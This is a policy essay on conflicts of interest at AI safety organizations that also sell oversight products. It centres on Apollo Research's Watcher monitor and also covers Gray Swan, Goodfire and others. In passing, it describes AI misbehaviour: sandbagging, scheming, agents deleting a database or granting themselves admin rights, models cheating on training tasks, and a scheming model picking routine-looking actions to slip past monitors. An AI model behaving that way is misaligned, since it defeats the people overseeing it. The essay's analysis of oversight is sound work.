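# When AI alignment research organizations also sell oversight products

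## What are oversight products, and where can selling them conflict with research?

An oversight product is a tool or service sold for testing, monitoring or explaining the behavior of AI systems. Many sellers are ordinary software companies, but a few are research organizations that set out to study how advanced AI could go wrong and now also sell to customers who want protection against those failures. The income can pay for research that donors would not fund, and a paying customer is some evidence that a tool is useful. But the organization then has a financial interest in which dangers people worry about and in how well its own product appears to work.

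### Alignment research and its tools

Alignment is an AI system's tendency to act as people intend. A misaligned system may be able to do what people want but tend to do something else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the intentions that count are those of a developer, a user or society as a whole.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models and funds research, sets out two problems in *Our priority research areas*: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and designing systems that don't attempt them. Monitoring software addresses the first problem and is a natural product to sell. The second requires new theory and training methods, which are harder to sell. The second problem may also matter more in the long run, since the UK government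 says in *The Alignment Project* that today's training and control methods are probably insufficient for future systems.

Evaluations are structured tests in which evaluators write a set of tasks, run the model on them many times and score what it does, before or after release. A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability, or that it held back, which researchers call sandbagging. Some sandbagging may show up only in the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers, so access to the model matters as much as the choice of tasks. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5. Groups working on biological and cyber risks could try the model with and without its safeguards, and several other organizations could read its chain of thought.

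Some monitors, often AI models themselves, check an AI system's actions while it is running. When a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its own, is about to execute a command, the monitor compares the command with what the user asked for, then allows it, blocks it or alerts a person. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* gives the example of an unrequested change to a live system, which the company's product Watcher blocks with a stated reason. Other monitors read the logs afterwards. They can catch patterns that develop more slowly, but too late to prevent anything in that session. With any monitor, catching more dangers means more false alarms, and customers probably notice false alarms before missed dangers.

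Interpretability tools examine a model's internal workings. A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers at each layer, and researchers search those numbers for patterns associated with a concept or an intention. A tool built on such a pattern might warn of deception that isn't visible in the model's text. How much to rely on these readings is still disputed.

### Who buys them

Developers, the companies that train the most capable models, buy tests of their own systems. OpenAI offers to pay every outside assessor, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline payment. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the result. This rule removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an auditor may still suspect that the next contract, or continued access, depends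 on a favorable finding.

Companies that use AI agents buy tools to monitor them. When Apollo Research introduced its monitor, Watcher, it argued in *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) that a firm with hundreds of coding agents cannot have its staff read every line of code. This claim helps Apollo sell Watcher, but it is hard to dispute.

Governments buy expertise from a field so small that the same few organizations keep dealing with each other in different roles. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under EU law, planned to spend €9,080,000 on outside technical help, divided into six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, leads the consortium that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The consortium will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments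 of frontier models over three years, according to the group's announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). One of its members, the Paris organization SaferAI, had won a British contract four months earlier to review UK AISI's own risk assessment methods. The award notice from Britain's science and technology department, DSIT's *Justification* (2025), lists a price of £63,542.92. SaferAI was the only bidder because the department saw no technically qualified competitor.

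### Researcher, assessor and seller

An organization in this market can do research on which risks matter, assess a particular developer's models or safety claims, and sell a remedy.

Outsiders can easily mistake research for assessment. METR, a research group that develops ways of testing frontier models, ran early trials on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude that some people took for audits. METR responded in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (2024) that the trials were informal pilots or research collaborations. Its staff worked under nondisclosure agreements and had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what they found. They could not train GPT-4 further for the tests, and they never had the version that OpenAI released. Brundage and colleagues use the word "audit" for a systematic, evidence-based examination that gives others assurance about a claim or a standard.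 METR's pilots could teach researchers a good deal, but they did not give the public that assurance.

Harrow, an invented example, is an organization whose roles can conflict. It studies coding agents that hide their mistakes, tests one developer's models before release, and sells a monitor that catches hidden mistakes.

Suppose Harrow's researchers have money for one more study. They could look further into hidden mistakes, which the monitor catches, or into sandbagging, which no Harrow product addresses. Either choice is defensible, but only the study of hidden mistakes brings in customers, so selling conflicts with research here.

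Assessment conflicts with research because the researchers need access to the developer's unreleased models for their own papers. The developer could respond to a harsh assessment by withdrawing that access, which would leave them without next year's data.

Selling monitors could bias Harrow's assessments in either direction. If the developer has built its own monitor, a bad grade for it helps Harrow's sales, but if the developer has bought Harrow's monitor, a bad grade embarrasses Harrow. In practice, Apollo Research already does both kinds of work. It sells Watcher and has also probed the monitors that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own coding agents, according to 2026 summaries that it lists beside *Apollo's product vision* (2026).

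### A conflict of interest is a condition

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written by a medical ethics committee, defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest may unduly influence judgment about a primary one. Harrow's primary interest is an accurate account of AI risk, and its revenue is a secondary interest. The conflict exists whether or not the revenue ever sways anyone, so pointing it out implies nothing about the honesty of the staff.

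The committee counts recognition and career advancement as secondary interests, and it regards most such interests as legitimate within limits. Policies focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate. The committee does not assume that money corrupts people more than ambition does.

People in Harrow's position often answer that others should judge the work, not who paid for it. The National Academies committee replies that many of the people affected by a professional's decision cannot judge whether it is sound, and that those who can may only be able to after the damage is done. The objection is stronger for some AI research than for medicine, because if Harrow tests a public model and releases its code, a rival can rerun the experiment. It is much weaker for tests of unreleased models, which hardly anyone outside the developer can repeat.

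### Five threats to independence

Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts, so accountants have had to develop more precise terms for the problem. IESBA (2025), the board that writes the international code of ethics for accountants, names five threats to professional judgment, each with a plausible counterpart at Harrow.

| Threat | Meaning for an accountant | Example at Harrow |
|---|---|---|
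| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways the accountant's judgment | The monitor sells better when buyers fear hidden mistakes, and Harrow ranks that danger above others on thin evidence |
| Self-review | The accountant fails to examine properly earlier work by the same firm, on which a present judgment relies | Harrow grades a developer's safeguards, which include Harrow's monitor |
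| Advocacy | The accountant promotes a client's position at the cost of objectivity | Harrow lobbies lawmakers, on a customer's behalf, to accept monitoring in place of limits on release |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the accountant too sympathetic | After a year inside the developer, Harrow's testers accept its engineers' explanations without checking |
| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the accountant from acting objectively | The developer hints that a harsh report will end Harrow's early access to models |

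Two of the five threats, familiarity and intimidation, can affect any evaluator that works closely with a developer, including one funded by donations rather than product sales. Self-review is the threat most specific to sellers because it arises whenever a customer's safeguards include the assessor's own product.

In accounting, clients usually intimidate auditors by threatening their fees. IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code* describes an important client whose chief executive threatens to fire the auditors if they spend extra time on foreign transactions. An AI developer can also withhold access to its model. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and only sometimes for funding. An evaluator that refuses all payment is therefore still exposed to pressure.

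Product income could instead reduce the pressure. Fee dependence is the share of an assessor's income that comes from the party it assesses. Brundage and colleagues observe that an audit firm could more easily keep this share low if it also served companies outside frontier AI or did other work. If Harrow earned most of its money from banks that run coding agents, it could better afford to lose the developer's contract. But those sales would give Harrow a larger stake in its monitor's reputation, which could threaten its independence in a different way.

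An accountant who identifies a threat must decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, IESBA requires the accountant to remove the cause, apply a safeguard or give up the work. AI evaluators have no code as settled as this. Their standards are new, and most evaluators work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

IESBA distinguishes two kinds of independence. Independence of mind, which American regulators call independence in fact, means that the assessor reaches a conclusion unaffected by influences that compromise judgment. Independence in appearance depends on what a reasonable and informed third party would conclude from the relevant facts. That third party need not be an accountant but must know enough to weigh the facts fairly.

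When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) revised its auditor rules in 2000, it justified the second standard on the practical ground that people can generally assess a state of mind only through external facts. In a 2020 release, the SEC also cited the Supreme Court's 1984 opinion in *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.*, which said it is "not enough that financial statements be accurate" because the public must also perceive them as accurate.

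An evaluator's apparent independence doesn't always match its actual impartiality. Harrow might grade its own monitor honestly, and an informed outsider would still have good reason to doubt the grade. An evaluator that sells nothing and takes no money from developers might look independent even though its lead tester privately admires the developer and always gives it the benefit of the doubt.

The National Academies committee objects to policies that contrast "actual" with "perceived" conflicts of interest, because the contrast suggests that no conflict exists until someone lets it influence their judgment. Harrow has a real conflict from the day it takes on both roles, though it is uncertain whether its judgments suffer.

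### Nonprofits, companies and investors

An organization's legal form affects how much pressure it faces to sell. A nonprofit has no shareholders and must spend any surplus on its purpose, but it may charge for services, as FAR.AI does under its European contract. Under fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives donations for a project that has no charitable status of its own and handles the project's legal and financial administration, usually for a fee.

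A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside profit. It has shareholders and can raise venture funding. Venture investors buy part of a young company, hoping for a large gain when it lists on a stock exchange or another firm buys it. Most of these investments disappoint, so the investors tend to push for fast growth over a modest, steady income. Brundage and colleagues would accept both nonprofit and for-profit auditors, provided they avoid relying heavily on any one client and keep auditing strictly separate from consulting.

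### What product income might change

Product income could change which risks an organization studies. Customers pay to prevent failures they already see, such as an agent that deletes files, and few will pay today for work on systems that do not yet exist. The harm from such a shift depends on transfer, the degree to which lessons from products for today's AI also reduce the risks of much more capable AI. If transfer is high, the organization may lose little and could gain data that it would never get in a laboratory. A group that turned to coding agents after launching a product may simply have followed the technology, so timing alone is weak evidence that product income changed its research.

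Income could also change what an organization publishes. A seller might delay a result that embarrasses a customer, or leave out a test that its own monitor failed. This is harder to detect than a change in research topic, because outsiders usually don't know that an unpublished result exists.

Selling oversight products can affect how much outsiders trust an organization's warnings, even if its research and publication stay the same. Outsiders may discount a sound warning because the company issuing it sells the remedy, or they may give it more weight because the company sees real agents fail every day.

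## Why did Apollo Research start selling a monitoring product?

Eight researchers and engineers launched Apollo Research in London in May 2023 to find out whether AI models deceive the people who rely on them. They wanted it to become an outside auditor for developers, and they were already considering selling a product. In the launch announcement, they left its legal form open. It might become a public benefit corporation, depending on how much money philanthropists offered and whether the founders could find a product that both increased safety and sold. They suggested audits, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and interpretability tools. They would have preferred donors or governments to pay for everything, because trying to maximize profit from such services "introduces obvious perverse incentives".

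### From sponsored project to company

Rethink Priorities, a research charity, acted as Apollo's fiscal sponsor. Apollo estimated that it was $1.4 million short for its first year and could make good use of $7–10 million beyond what it had. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, supplied part of the money, recommending $1,535,480 in June 2023 (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*) and another $2,178,700 later (*Apollo Research — General Support*).

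The founders had planned to leave their sponsor within a year, but it took them more than two and a half. *Apollo Research is becoming a PBC* (Apollo Research, 2026) attributes the change to growing demand for Apollo's research and evaluations, which Apollo thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet at scale. Apollo also expected AI safety to become a large market that it could help shape. It did not report that donations had run out, and philanthropists would continue to fund part of its governance work and research. But an organization that wants to become much larger can need more money than even generous donors provide, so the founders' 2023 condition about philanthropic funding may have played a part.

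The new company needed research that the nonprofit owned. Apollo hired an outside firm to value it, and the company paid the nonprofit that price. The valuation was a safeguard against selling the research for too little, which would have passed part of the donors' charitable gifts to private shareholders. However, Apollo's announcement disclosed neither the price nor the name of the valuer, so outsiders cannot judge whether the price was fair. The nonprofit will spend its remaining money on its original mission, including research into scheming, in which an AI pursues its own goals while appearing to share its developer's.

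Apollo also raised a seed round, a young company's first substantial sale of shares. The venture firm 50Y led it, and nine other investors joined, including Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Investors offered more than Apollo accepted, though Apollo did not announce the amount. Apollo described the investors as supporters of its mission. That may well be true, but they could still disagree with Apollo's researchers about what an independent evaluator should sell. For instance, 50Y, whose full name is Fifty Years, publishes ideas for safety startups. One of these, in *Build an Aligned AI Future*, is a company that would sell evaluations together with consulting, a combination that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid.

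Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board as "mission seats" to protect its mission from commercial pressure. The directors who hold them must be independent of the company and its funders, and have a special mandate to put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, took the first mission seat. The board had three seats at the time, so the other two directors could outvote him if decisions are made by simple majority. Two mission directors on a board of six could also be outvoted. Apollo did not explain in its announcement who appoints or removes mission directors, or whether one can veto a decision. A dissenting director could still warn the others or resign publicly, which might matter a lot to a company that depends on its reputation.

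Apollo promised to build the product in a separate arm while continuing to grow its research. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a scheming research team that runs evaluations with developers, and a monitoring team whose research and product subteams "feed into each other". The scheming researchers therefore work apart from the product, while the monitoring researchers share a team with the people who build it. Apollo counts its tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors as monitoring research, so the team that builds Watcher also runs those tests.

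### What Watcher does

Watcher began mainly as a way to analyze logs. In January 2026 Apollo Research had a basic working version and asked organizations with many agent logs to share them for analysis. A month later it announced a partnership with Tailscale, whose gateway, Aperture, collects the logs of all the agents in a company. Apollo Research said Watcher could then detect more than twenty kinds of failure and flag them to a person. It also planned for Watcher to block dangerous actions before they ran, which Watcher could do by May.

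According to Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, the current version of Watcher sends an agent's proposed action through up to three stages. Fixed rules settle the obvious cases, such as reading a file, which make up 55% of the actions in Apollo's own traffic. A cheap language model checks the rest and passes the suspicious ones, about 6% of all actions, to a stronger, more expensive model, which makes the final decision. Both models score severity from 1 (harmless) to 10 (catastrophic for the organization), and a customer can choose the score at which Watcher blocks an action.

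Apollo defines severity as loss of control, which can take two forms. An agent may leave files, data or servers in a state the user did not intend, for instance by deleting a shared database. Or it may show that the user's wishes no longer guide it, for instance by giving itself administrator rights its task does not require, even if it has done no damage yet. Apollo thinks most failures today are of the first kind, and it expects the second to become the more common one as agents work for longer without supervision.

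Apollo reports that, with default settings, Watcher catches 92.9% of high-severity actions, blocks no harmless ones, and adds 3–5% to the cost of running the agent. Apollo built the test set of 1,965 actions from 900 sessions by inserting failures into records of real coding work. This is reasonable, since truly catastrophic actions are rare in real logs. But Apollo wrote the failures itself and chose the models and thresholds to do well on its own evaluations, so the result likely overstates Watcher's performance somewhat. It also gives little evidence of how well Watcher would catch an agent that is trying to evade it.

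### Hobbhahn's case for selling

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, published a personal argument for the change, *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), alongside the announcement. It defends products that make money and also reduce the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hobbhahn uses "AGI" to mean systems that could competently run safety research projects that would take a human expert six months or more. He is less sure that the argument holds for superintelligent systems.

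Selling safety products moves a company in a useful direction if customers want to pay for roughly the same things that reduce extreme risks. Otherwise, Hobbhahn writes, such products are "an actively bad idea", because the company will follow its customers away from the important work. He thinks customers' needs have moved closer to that work since late 2024, when researchers began to see "baby versions" of failures that theorists had predicted, including scheming and models that knowingly cheat on their training tasks. Ordinary customers sometimes encounter such failures too, which gives them an obvious reason to buy a monitor. He gives the example of a coding agent on the Replit platform that deleted a database.

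**A large future market.** As AI systems take over more of the economy, people will need tools to keep those systems safe. Companies' spending on computer security equals about 5–10% of the information technology market, and Hobbhahn thinks AI safety could reach a similar share, or a much lower one if alignment turns out to be easy. Since private firms and governments lead almost every industry, he would rather have leading safety firms that understand extreme risks than ones that learn about them from accidents. In a shorter version of the essay, he puts the potential market at a meaningful percentage of the entire economy. The comparison with computer security doesn't support that larger estimate, because security spending is a share of what firms spend on computers, which is far less than the value of everything they do with them.

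Hobbhahn expects AI systems to do more and more safety work, including writing tests, attacking models and reading logs, and this takes computing power. He estimates that one could spend $10–100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027, though he concedes that today's automated pipelines still need too much human help. Even $10 million is more than twice the total of Open Philanthropy's two grants to Apollo. He also guesses that venture investors move faster than foundations. These are good reasons to raise private money for work that has customers, but weaker ones for work that has none, which Hobbhahn himself would leave to philanthropists.

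Hobbhahn doubts that the market will solve safety on its own. One objection to Apollo selling a product is that if safety products are profitable, other firms could build them, and people who care about extreme risks could work on something that nobody will pay for. Hobbhahn replies that someone has to create this market first, and that it could otherwise take years to develop. He also thinks that firms interested only in profit would lack the necessary experts and would prepare for failures they have already seen, while neglecting ones that must never happen even once.

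The claim about timing looks weaker than the claim about motives. Bratton reports in *'Guardian' Apps Aim to Stop AI Agents From Going Rogue* that ServiceNow, a large business software firm, and several startups are developing AI to monitor and stop other companies' agents. Anthropic and OpenAI already provide monitors with their coding agents. So the market for catching ordinary failures has developed without much need for a mission-driven founder. But Apollo Research said in a hiring post that its product, Watcher, is one of the few security products that also target misalignment, such as deception and attempts to escape oversight.

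This answer makes Hobbhahn's case depend on fairly narrow conditions. Customers must value protection against misalignment enough to pay for it, or Apollo cannot support itself with the product. But if they value it very highly, ordinary security firms will hire the experts and offer the same thing. His case is strongest while demand exists but few sellers know how to meet it, and it is hard to predict how long that will last.

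### Transfer, the premise under the argument

All of this depends on transfer, which Hobbhahn calls "load-bearing". If transfer is low, a product that sells well is mostly a distraction from his stated purpose.

He expects knowledge gained from current systems to apply to future ones because he thinks AGI will be a scaled-up version of what exists now. It would have roughly the same architecture, with much more training on long tasks and some breakthroughs in memory and continual learning. Tools for running evaluations and much of computer security should then remain useful. Monitoring might still work even if a future model's written reasoning becomes unreadable, because the model would probably still act on other systems through code and English, which a monitor can read.

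He also expects knowledge to carry over from common problems to rare ones. Many companies want to stop agents from leaking private data, and far fewer will ever pay to detect a scheming model inside an AI developer. But a monitoring pipeline that judges the severity of leaks well may adapt easily to other failures, and access controls that stop a dishonest employee can also stop a misaligned AI. Products for common problems also produce more evidence, and produce it sooner.

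Some people in the field reject the premise altogether. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, an essay that does not discuss Apollo, responds to researchers who became more optimistic after studying today's models. It argues that their studies may be right about present AI but cannot refute the older, pessimistic arguments, which are about a different subject. On this view, a million blocked file deletions would be no evidence about AGI. Hobbhahn writes that his case should not convince anyone who thinks progress depends mainly on new theory.

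Apollo's own scheming research gives another reason for doubt. In its May 2026 update, Apollo Research predicts that future models will be much harder to align than current ones and that misalignment will become harder to detect, mainly because models will understand their situation better. It adds that tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. A capable scheming model would choose actions that look routine. A monitor tuned on careless agents may have learned little about such actions, because an agent that carelessly deletes the wrong folder makes no effort to hide it.

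Some parts of a monitor probably transfer better than others. The software that intercepts, holds and records an action should work for almost any agent, however capable. Apollo can replace the model that judges the action whenever a better one comes out. The collection of known failures, which Apollo advertises as its research advantage, is the part most likely to go out of date. So the premise seems plausible for the software that handles actions, but much less certain for judging which actions are dangerous. Hobbhahn considers monitoring the most promising case for transfer, but notes that nobody has yet verified that transfer in practice.

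### Where Hobbhahn expects selling to fail

Hobbhahn does not recommend the approach for the whole field. Theoretical research has no clear business case, so market feedback would push it toward something else. He thinks the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Alignment Research Center, two nonprofits known for such work, should probably not become companies. He says much the same of most AI governance work, apart from some consulting. Other research could cover its costs on a small scale but would never grow fast enough for investors, and he would place it in a nonprofit, a small consultancy or a loss-making division of a larger organization.

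A company that does start selling can get "pulled sideways", his term for a gradual move toward whatever earns more. He gives three examples:

- A company sells safety evaluations to developers, who then ask for tests of ability and for practice environments in which to train their models. These earn more.
- A company builds safety monitors that can also measure how capable an agent is. Customers will pay more for that, so the company puts more effort into it.
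- A company makes safety tools for AGI developers, finds too few of them to live on, and turns to other products for ordinary businesses without a clear argument for transfer.

The company's staff could defend every step in each example, which is why Hobbhahn worries about motivated reasoning, in himself as well as in others. A founder can argue that training environments bring in money for safety research, or that building a monitor for failures unrelated to safety teaches the team to build better monitors in general. He thinks both arguments are sometimes true, but it is hard to know when, and the person deciding has a financial reason to believe them.

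Apollo's marketing contains something close to Hobbhahn's monitor example. In a sales article for *Watcher*, Apollo Research promises help with agents that ignore instructions or produce messy code. It concedes that these are engineering failures, not security failures, but adds that the same infrastructure can catch both. The feature is sensible for a software team, and one feature doesn't prove that Apollo's priorities have changed, but it does show that the temptation Hobbhahn described arose early.

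He suggests that funders could delay the choice of legal form by paying a team for six months while it explored whether its research could become a product. If it could, their money would become shares in a public benefit corporation, and otherwise it would count as a donation to a nonprofit. The team would be under less pressure to find a business case, although a funder who hoped for shares might not be neutral about the result.

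### Replies on the forum

Some readers thought Hobbhahn was too cautious. One commenter on *The case for AGI safety products* argued that successful startups usually change direction at least once, and that a founder who considers only products with a direct benefit to AGI safety will probably find no customers. The commenter thought it would be better to build whatever sells, then return a year later with more money and a larger team to build the safety product. This would remove the need for transfer, since the first product would only have to earn money. But the plan depends on the founders still wanting to build the safety product after a year of serving other customers, and on their investors agreeing. Hobbhahn's warning about motivated reasoning is aimed at this kind of plan.

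Another supporter argued that more reliable and controllable AI is worth more to the firms that use it. Companies would therefore invest in alignment for their own profit, and skilled people and capital would follow. The supporter called this a "negative alignment tax", in contrast to the common assumption that safety reduces performance.

The same observation worried a commenter who was thinking of building monitors. If companies now hold back because their agents are unreliable, a good monitor will lead them to use more AI, which makes more powerful models more profitable to develop. The commenter suggested asking whether a developer that cared about safety only as far as profit required might build the same product. Someone involved in Apollo's decision to make monitors accepted that monitors could make commercial AI more effective, but thought them quite unlikely to speed up the most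 advanced models, since hundreds of people already work on that full-time. The commenter answered that those people aren't building monitors, and that the money matters even if the technology doesn't. Apollo's reply doesn't resolve this objection. One small company's effect on total investment in AI is probably tiny, but Hobbhahn hopes for an industry worth billions, which would have a larger effect.

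The commenter also thought monitors could help research by collecting many realistic examples of misalignment, which many safety researchers lack. But the examples may contain a customer's private code, so they are difficult to share. Apollo plans to publish risk reports based on large deployments, which could provide some of this benefit if customers agree.

Others asked whether being a public benefit corporation mattered at all. One commenter noted that ordinary companies such as Ben & Jerry's have long made choices that seemed to reduce their profits, and defended them as good for business in the long run. By this argument, founders who choose the public benefit form make raising money slightly harder in return for a freedom that other founders already have. Someone at Fulcrum Research, another safety startup, replied that no investor had seemed to care about its legal form when it first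 raised money.

### Apollo's rules on conflicts of interest

Apollo Research published four rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* in November 2025, two months before it announced the product company. The document covers some details of a longer internal policy, which may go further. A year later, the published version still had the same four rules.

Apollo asks anyone who commissions its work to pay a fair market price. It argues that evaluators should be paid properly, as their counterparts in older industries are, at least until the field finds a better arrangement. Charging full price also means that donors don't subsidize tests for some of the world's richest companies. But it makes Apollo more dependent on fees, and Apollo has set no public limit on the share of its income that may come from one developer.

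Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the outcome of its work, and OpenAI has the same policy for the assessors it pays. Neither policy removes the worry that an assessor might go easy on a client to win the next contract.

Apollo also refuses "miscellaneous grants or investments", outside the evaluation contracts themselves, from organizations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Otherwise, a developer could try to influence Apollo by offering a generous research grant shortly before a difficult test. The rule doesn't make clear whether Apollo would now accept a grant that developers fund indirectly. The AI Safety Fund gave Apollo a grant to build monitors for scheming, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped to finance that fund, along with several philanthropists. Those four companies also founded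 the Forum, which took over the fund's management in 2025. The risk of influence seems small, because no single developer chose Apollo and more than 100 proposals competed for 11 grants.

Shareholders raise a similar difficulty, because Apollo's rule excludes Anthropic as an investor but doesn't cover investors who own part of Anthropic. Macroscopic Ventures, one of Apollo's seed investors, took part in two early Anthropic funding rounds, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. The entry doesn't make clear whether Macroscopic still holds the shares.

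Staff with a financial interest in a developer must recuse themselves from evaluating it. This rule applies to an employee who owns OpenAI shares, but not to one who owns Apollo shares and would profit if an evaluation made Watcher look more necessary.

Under the last rule, Apollo turns down work that would misrepresent its research or results. This could protect it from a client who wants to quote only part of a finding, but Apollo decides what counts as misrepresentation.

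None of the four rules covers products. A license purchase is neither a grant nor an investment, so the published rules would allow a developer to buy Watcher, and Apollo could then evaluate safeguards that included its own monitor. Developers also supply the models Watcher runs on. By default, it uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to screen actions and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to make final decisions. Customers can choose other models, so neither company could easily shut Watcher down, but Apollo has a commercial relationship with both that its published rules don't cover.

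### Customers and revenue

Apollo has published evidence that people use Watcher, but not how much money it earns. Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* puts the volume at trillions of agent tokens a month, a token being a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. The users are engineering teams at "agent-building scale-ups and multinational enterprises", which the paper does not name. The volume is a poor guide to the number of customers, because a few large firms could account for all of it. If each of a thousand engineers ran agents that processed a billion tokens a month, the total would be a trillion.

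Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* offers a free version to anyone, so use of the product does not necessarily bring in income. Larger organizations can arrange an enterprise version by phone. In its 2026 announcements about Watcher, Apollo did not report revenue, the number of paying customers or the share of its budget that the product covers.

Apollo Research uses its evaluation work to help sell Watcher, its monitoring product. The best-known names on Watcher's sales site appear under the heading "Our track record": OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, the UK's AI Security Institute and the American standards agency NIST. Apollo says it has done evaluations and governance work for leading labs, governments and foundations, but it does not claim that any of the listed organizations bought Watcher. If a developer ended its relationship with Apollo, Apollo would now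 lose a selling point as well as a contract and access to models.

Without revenue figures, outsiders cannot tell how much Apollo depends on developers' fees. Watcher may already earn enough from ordinary businesses for Apollo to turn down a developer's contract, or investors may still provide most of Watcher's funding while developers' fees pay the evaluators.

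## How do other sellers of AI evaluation and monitoring earn their money?

Apollo sells to developers and to ordinary businesses, and it has investors who expect it to grow. Other companies in this market combine the same sources of money in different proportions and, like Apollo, publish little about how much each brings in. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, also works for developers but caps the share of its income that can come from them.

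### Tests for developers

Irregular, an Israeli company that started in 2023 as Pattern Labs, tests what new models could do in a cyberattack. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, according to CTech, and its tests range from getting past antivirus software to running offensive operations autonomously. When Irregular (2025) announced $80 million in new funding, it reported annual revenue in the "millions". It has also written a paper with the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, on the theft and misuse of AI models. Dan Lahav, its chief executive, told SiliconANGLE (2025) that Irregular is building both tests and safeguards. It could therefore be assessing models that its own safeguards protect.

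Developers buy several kinds of outside assessment. Some organizations run their own tests on models that OpenAI has not yet released, and individual experts test models on realistic problems from their fields and fill in a survey. Others review OpenAI's methods, as they did for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI had trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in areas such as biology and hacking, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Few organizations outside the large developers could repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked assessors to criticize it. After several weeks of review, OpenAI changed part of the procedure and published its reasons for rejecting other recommendations. Such a review costs an evaluator far less than running the experiment, but the evaluator has to rely on the client's data.

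OpenAI offers all of these assessors cash or credits regardless of their findings, because it wants the field to have stable funding. Credits cover the cost of running tests but not salaries, so an evaluator that takes only credits must raise most of its budget elsewhere. Such an evaluator makes no profit from OpenAI, but it would need new money for its tests if the credits stopped.

Developers also commission test questions, as OpenAI did when it paid the research group Epoch AI for problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

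The sample contract terms that OpenAI published let assessors reuse their results for research but not commercially, which makes it harder for a testing company to turn what it learns into a product. The terms also make the contract confidential, which would presumably prevent an assessor from publishing its fee. If other developers use similar terms, outsiders could not calculate how much an evaluator depends on developers' fees, even if the evaluator wanted them to.

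### One set of attacks, two groups of customers

Gray Swan, an AI security company founded by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, sells tests and protection. It runs Arena, a continuous competition in which more than 15,000 people try to make AI models misbehave. The competition has produced over a million records of attacks, which Gray Swan uses to train the models behind its two other products. Shade automatically attacks a customer's AI system before release, and Cygnal blocks dangerous behavior while the system is running.

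In *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, Link (2026) announced a $40 million funding round and reported more than 20 customers, including developers and large businesses. Gray Swan's work also appears in 11 recent system cards, documents that describe a model's tests and risks, from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

*Defining The Frontier of AI Security*, an article by Madrona, which co-led the funding round, argues that Gray Swan's product and its work for developers "are the same work". This benefits businesses that buy Cygnal, because the product draws on attacks on the newest models. But it also makes it difficult to separate assessment from product sales, as Brundage and colleagues want auditors to separate assessment from consulting. If Gray Swan stopped testing for developers to avoid a conflict of interest, its product might get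 worse.

Gray Swan has a closer tie to OpenAI than fees alone would create. Zico Kolter, a Gray Swan cofounder and its chief scientist, is on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. Kolter therefore has duties to a company whose models Gray Swan tests. That would be a conflict of interest even if Gray Swan worked for OpenAI for free, so a rule that covered only fees would not address it.

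### Interpretability tools and a possible buyer

Goodfire, a public benefit corporation in San Francisco, sells tools for examining and changing the internal workings of AI models. Its first platform, Ember, let outside researchers and companies do this over the internet. Goodfire named Apollo Research and the Japanese technology company Rakuten among the early users. It now offers a broader system for inspecting a model's training data, changing what the model learns and monitoring it in use.

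Goodfire works closely with a small number of partners. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organization. Some of this work has little to do with oversight. For example, Goodfire examined a biological model built by the company Prima Mente and found a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Medical customers make Goodfire less dependent on AI developers, but they could also draw its researchers away from safety, the kind of drift that Hobbhahn calls being "pulled sideways".

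Goodfire has continued to publish research that bears on safety. It used interpretability tools during training to halve the rate at which a language model made things up. In June 2026 it published a study of a method for detecting when a model recognizes that it is being tested. The method uses the scores the model assigns to possible next words. This matters to evaluators because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test.

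The AI developer Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million round in April 2025, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

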